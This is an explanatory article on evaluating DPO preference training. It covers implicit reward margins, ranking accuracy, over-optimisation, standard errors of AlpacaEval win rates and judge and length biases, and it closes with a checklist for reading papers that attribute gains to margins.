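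A drop in the probability of the chosen response may do more harm in agents that call software tools than in summarization. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations and found that a positive chosen reward identified the best checkpoint better than the margin or pair accuracy did. A possible reason is that a summary can be worded well in many ways, whereas a tool call may have only one correct form, so any probability that form loses goes to incorrect calls.

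### Two kinds of pair accuracy

The accuracy in TRL's log is reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive implicit margin. It differs from ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The red-wine pair counts as correct for reward accuracy but wrong for ranking accuracy.

Chen and colleagues calculated that if DPO fitted the true preference rates perfectly, Zephyr-7B-DPO would rank about 99% of pairs correctly by whole-response probability, at the median of the β values they tried. In their 2024 study, the model ranked only 42% correctly.

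Their explanation starts from the reference model. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability c higher than the chosen one, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the DPO loss falls below

−log σ(βc).

At β = 0.1, the policy ranks a pair with c = 10 correctly only when the pair's loss is below 0.31. For the red-wine pair, with c = 65, the loss must be below 0.0015, where its gradient is almost zero. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misordered pairs when the validation loss reached its minimum. Most of the growth in margins came from pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

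Ranking accuracy is useful in a log because it separates pairs that training has corrected from pairs that it has moved without correcting. Low ranking accuracy is not a fault in itself, because length strongly affects it and nobody uses the model to rank stored pairs. Chen and colleagues do not recommend it as a measure of quality.

### Why good margins can go with bad responses

Margins are measured on stored responses, not on the responses the model writes for users. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give an extreme case in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained Pythia 1B on pairs in which the chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle (a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start) and the rejected response was not. The trained model's implicit rewards ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, but the model could not write a single correct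 cycle, even for the training graphs.

This is possible because the implicit reward measures a change in probability. There can be a margin of δ between every correct and incorrect answer even if the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so if correct answers start with a total probability of one in a trillion, they can end below one in 45 million.

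Implicit margins also depend heavily on exact wording. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing, using four hand-written versions of each response. Implicit reward accuracy was 100% on those responses and about 2% on paraphrases. Explicit reward models built from the same language models scored 100% on both. A held-out set with new prompts but the same phrasing in the responses would not have revealed the problem, so some held-out pairs should contain paraphrased responses.

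On ordinary chat data the gap was smaller. These are averages over six models trained on UltraFeedback, with the absolute margins divided by the standard deviation of each model's rewards:

| Test pairs | Accuracy: explicit, implicit | Absolute margin: explicit, implicit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | 75.2%, 64.6% | 1.01, 0.81 |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5%, 60.2% | 0.98, 0.76 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1%, 72.0% | 0.81, 0.73 |

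The explicit models had the wider margins in every row, including the last, where they were less accurate.

### Over-optimisation

A model can keep improving on a learned reward while its responses get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this for separate reward models, with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on TL;DR with DPO and two related losses, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

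As the policy moved away from the reference model, the win rate rose and then fell. With a small β, which allows more movement, most runs peaked within the first quarter of an epoch. The results fit a curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reward models:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), with d = √KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports a hump more than this particular formula.

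Neither the training loss nor reward accuracy predicted the win rate among models of the same size. Chen and colleagues saw ranking accuracy and win rate rise together early in training and then move in opposite directions, while the test loss was still falling. RMO's win rate likewise peaked while its margins kept growing. A developer therefore cannot use margins to choose a checkpoint. They need to save several, including some from the first quarter of the first epoch, and judge fresh responses from each.

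### Whether a gain exceeds the noise

If a model wins a share p of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, the standard error of its win rate is

√[p(1 − p) / 805].

The final Llama model of Tsai and colleagues won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one. Its win rate was 48.3% with a standard error of 1.76 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 45% to 52%. If the results of two such models are independent, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of √2 × 1.76 = 2.5 points. A gain must therefore reach about 4.9 points to be significant at the 5% level, which is larger than the gains reported for most margin methods.

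Both models answer the same prompts, however, and tend to find the same ones hard. A paired analysis uses this. If model A alone wins a share b of the prompts and model B alone wins a share c, the difference is b − c and its standard error is

√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / 805].

Suppose A alone wins 160 prompts and B alone wins 120. The gain is 5.0 points, and the paired standard error is 2.1 instead of the unpaired 2.5. Pairing reduces the standard error more when the two models' results are more correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, it would be 1.1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations.

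In Tsai and colleagues' study, AlpacaEval reported standard errors of at most 0.26 points for length-controlled win rates, but these measure the error of the regression fit and don't account for the choice of prompts. A better estimate comes from drawing 805 prompts with replacement, refitting the regression for both models, and repeating this many times to see how much the difference between their win rates varies.

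Published standard errors are often too small for other reasons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical pipelines understate them by 40–60%, so the true errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. One possible reason is treating several sampled answers to the same prompt as independent when they are not. According to *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, correcting for this can more than triple the standard error.

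Testing on more prompts doesn't show how much the result would change if the developer trained the model again. Suppose win rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the paired standard error from the prompts is 1.76 points. With one run per method, the total standard error of the difference is √(1.76² + 2 × 2²) = 3.3 points. With five runs per method, it falls to about 2.2 points, and most of the remaining error comes from the prompts.

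Tuning can matter more than either. In Tsai and colleagues' study, switching between two learning rates changed the win rate against an older GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points. Choosing the best of many runs by their scores on the test prompts also inflates the result. If ten settings were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.76 points, the highest score would be 2.7 points above their true win rate on average.

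By these standards, the advantage of the ratio loss over AlphaDPO is unproven. All four differences reported in *ξ-DPO* are within about one unpaired standard error. The lead over SimPO is more convincing because it is consistent, at 1.9 to 3.3 points in all four comparisons.

### Judges and length

A judge's bias remains however many prompts and runs are added. In Tsai and colleagues' main runs, GPT-4o rated every candidate response, including its own, and later judged the results. They cite a study of this "preference leakage" that measured an average bias score of about 24% when one model both generated the data and judged the results, and 3–9% when the two models came from the same family. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the gain over the untrained model fell from 13.6 to 8.4 points. Worse ratings or a smaller resemblance to GPT-4o could explain the drop.

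*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports win rates of 68% and 65% against DPO, as judged by a Skywork reward model. The trained model's answers were shorter on average, so a bias toward longer answers doesn't explain the result. But the win rates measure agreement with only one reward model, and people or an unrelated judge might prefer the answers less often.

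Any table of results should include a column for answer length. Tsai and colleagues' Mistral model went from 1,375 characters per answer to 7,506, and nobody has validated the length correction for answers that long. Comparing answers of similar length is a useful check. A length penalty during training does not fix over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues used one and still saw the win rate rise and then fall.

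### Reading a paper that credits its gains to margins

1. Which scorer produced the margins, and did it also label the pairs or judge the results?
2. Did the researchers divide by length, β or a standard deviation, and did they keep the sign?
3. How many pairs did each method train on, and does a random subset of the same size do as well?
4. Did every method get the same number of updates and the same amount of tuning?
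5. How long are the answers, and does the gain survive at matched length?
6. How many training seeds did each method get, and is the difference larger than its paired standard error?
7. Is the judge unrelated to the models that wrote and rated the training data, and does a second judge agree?
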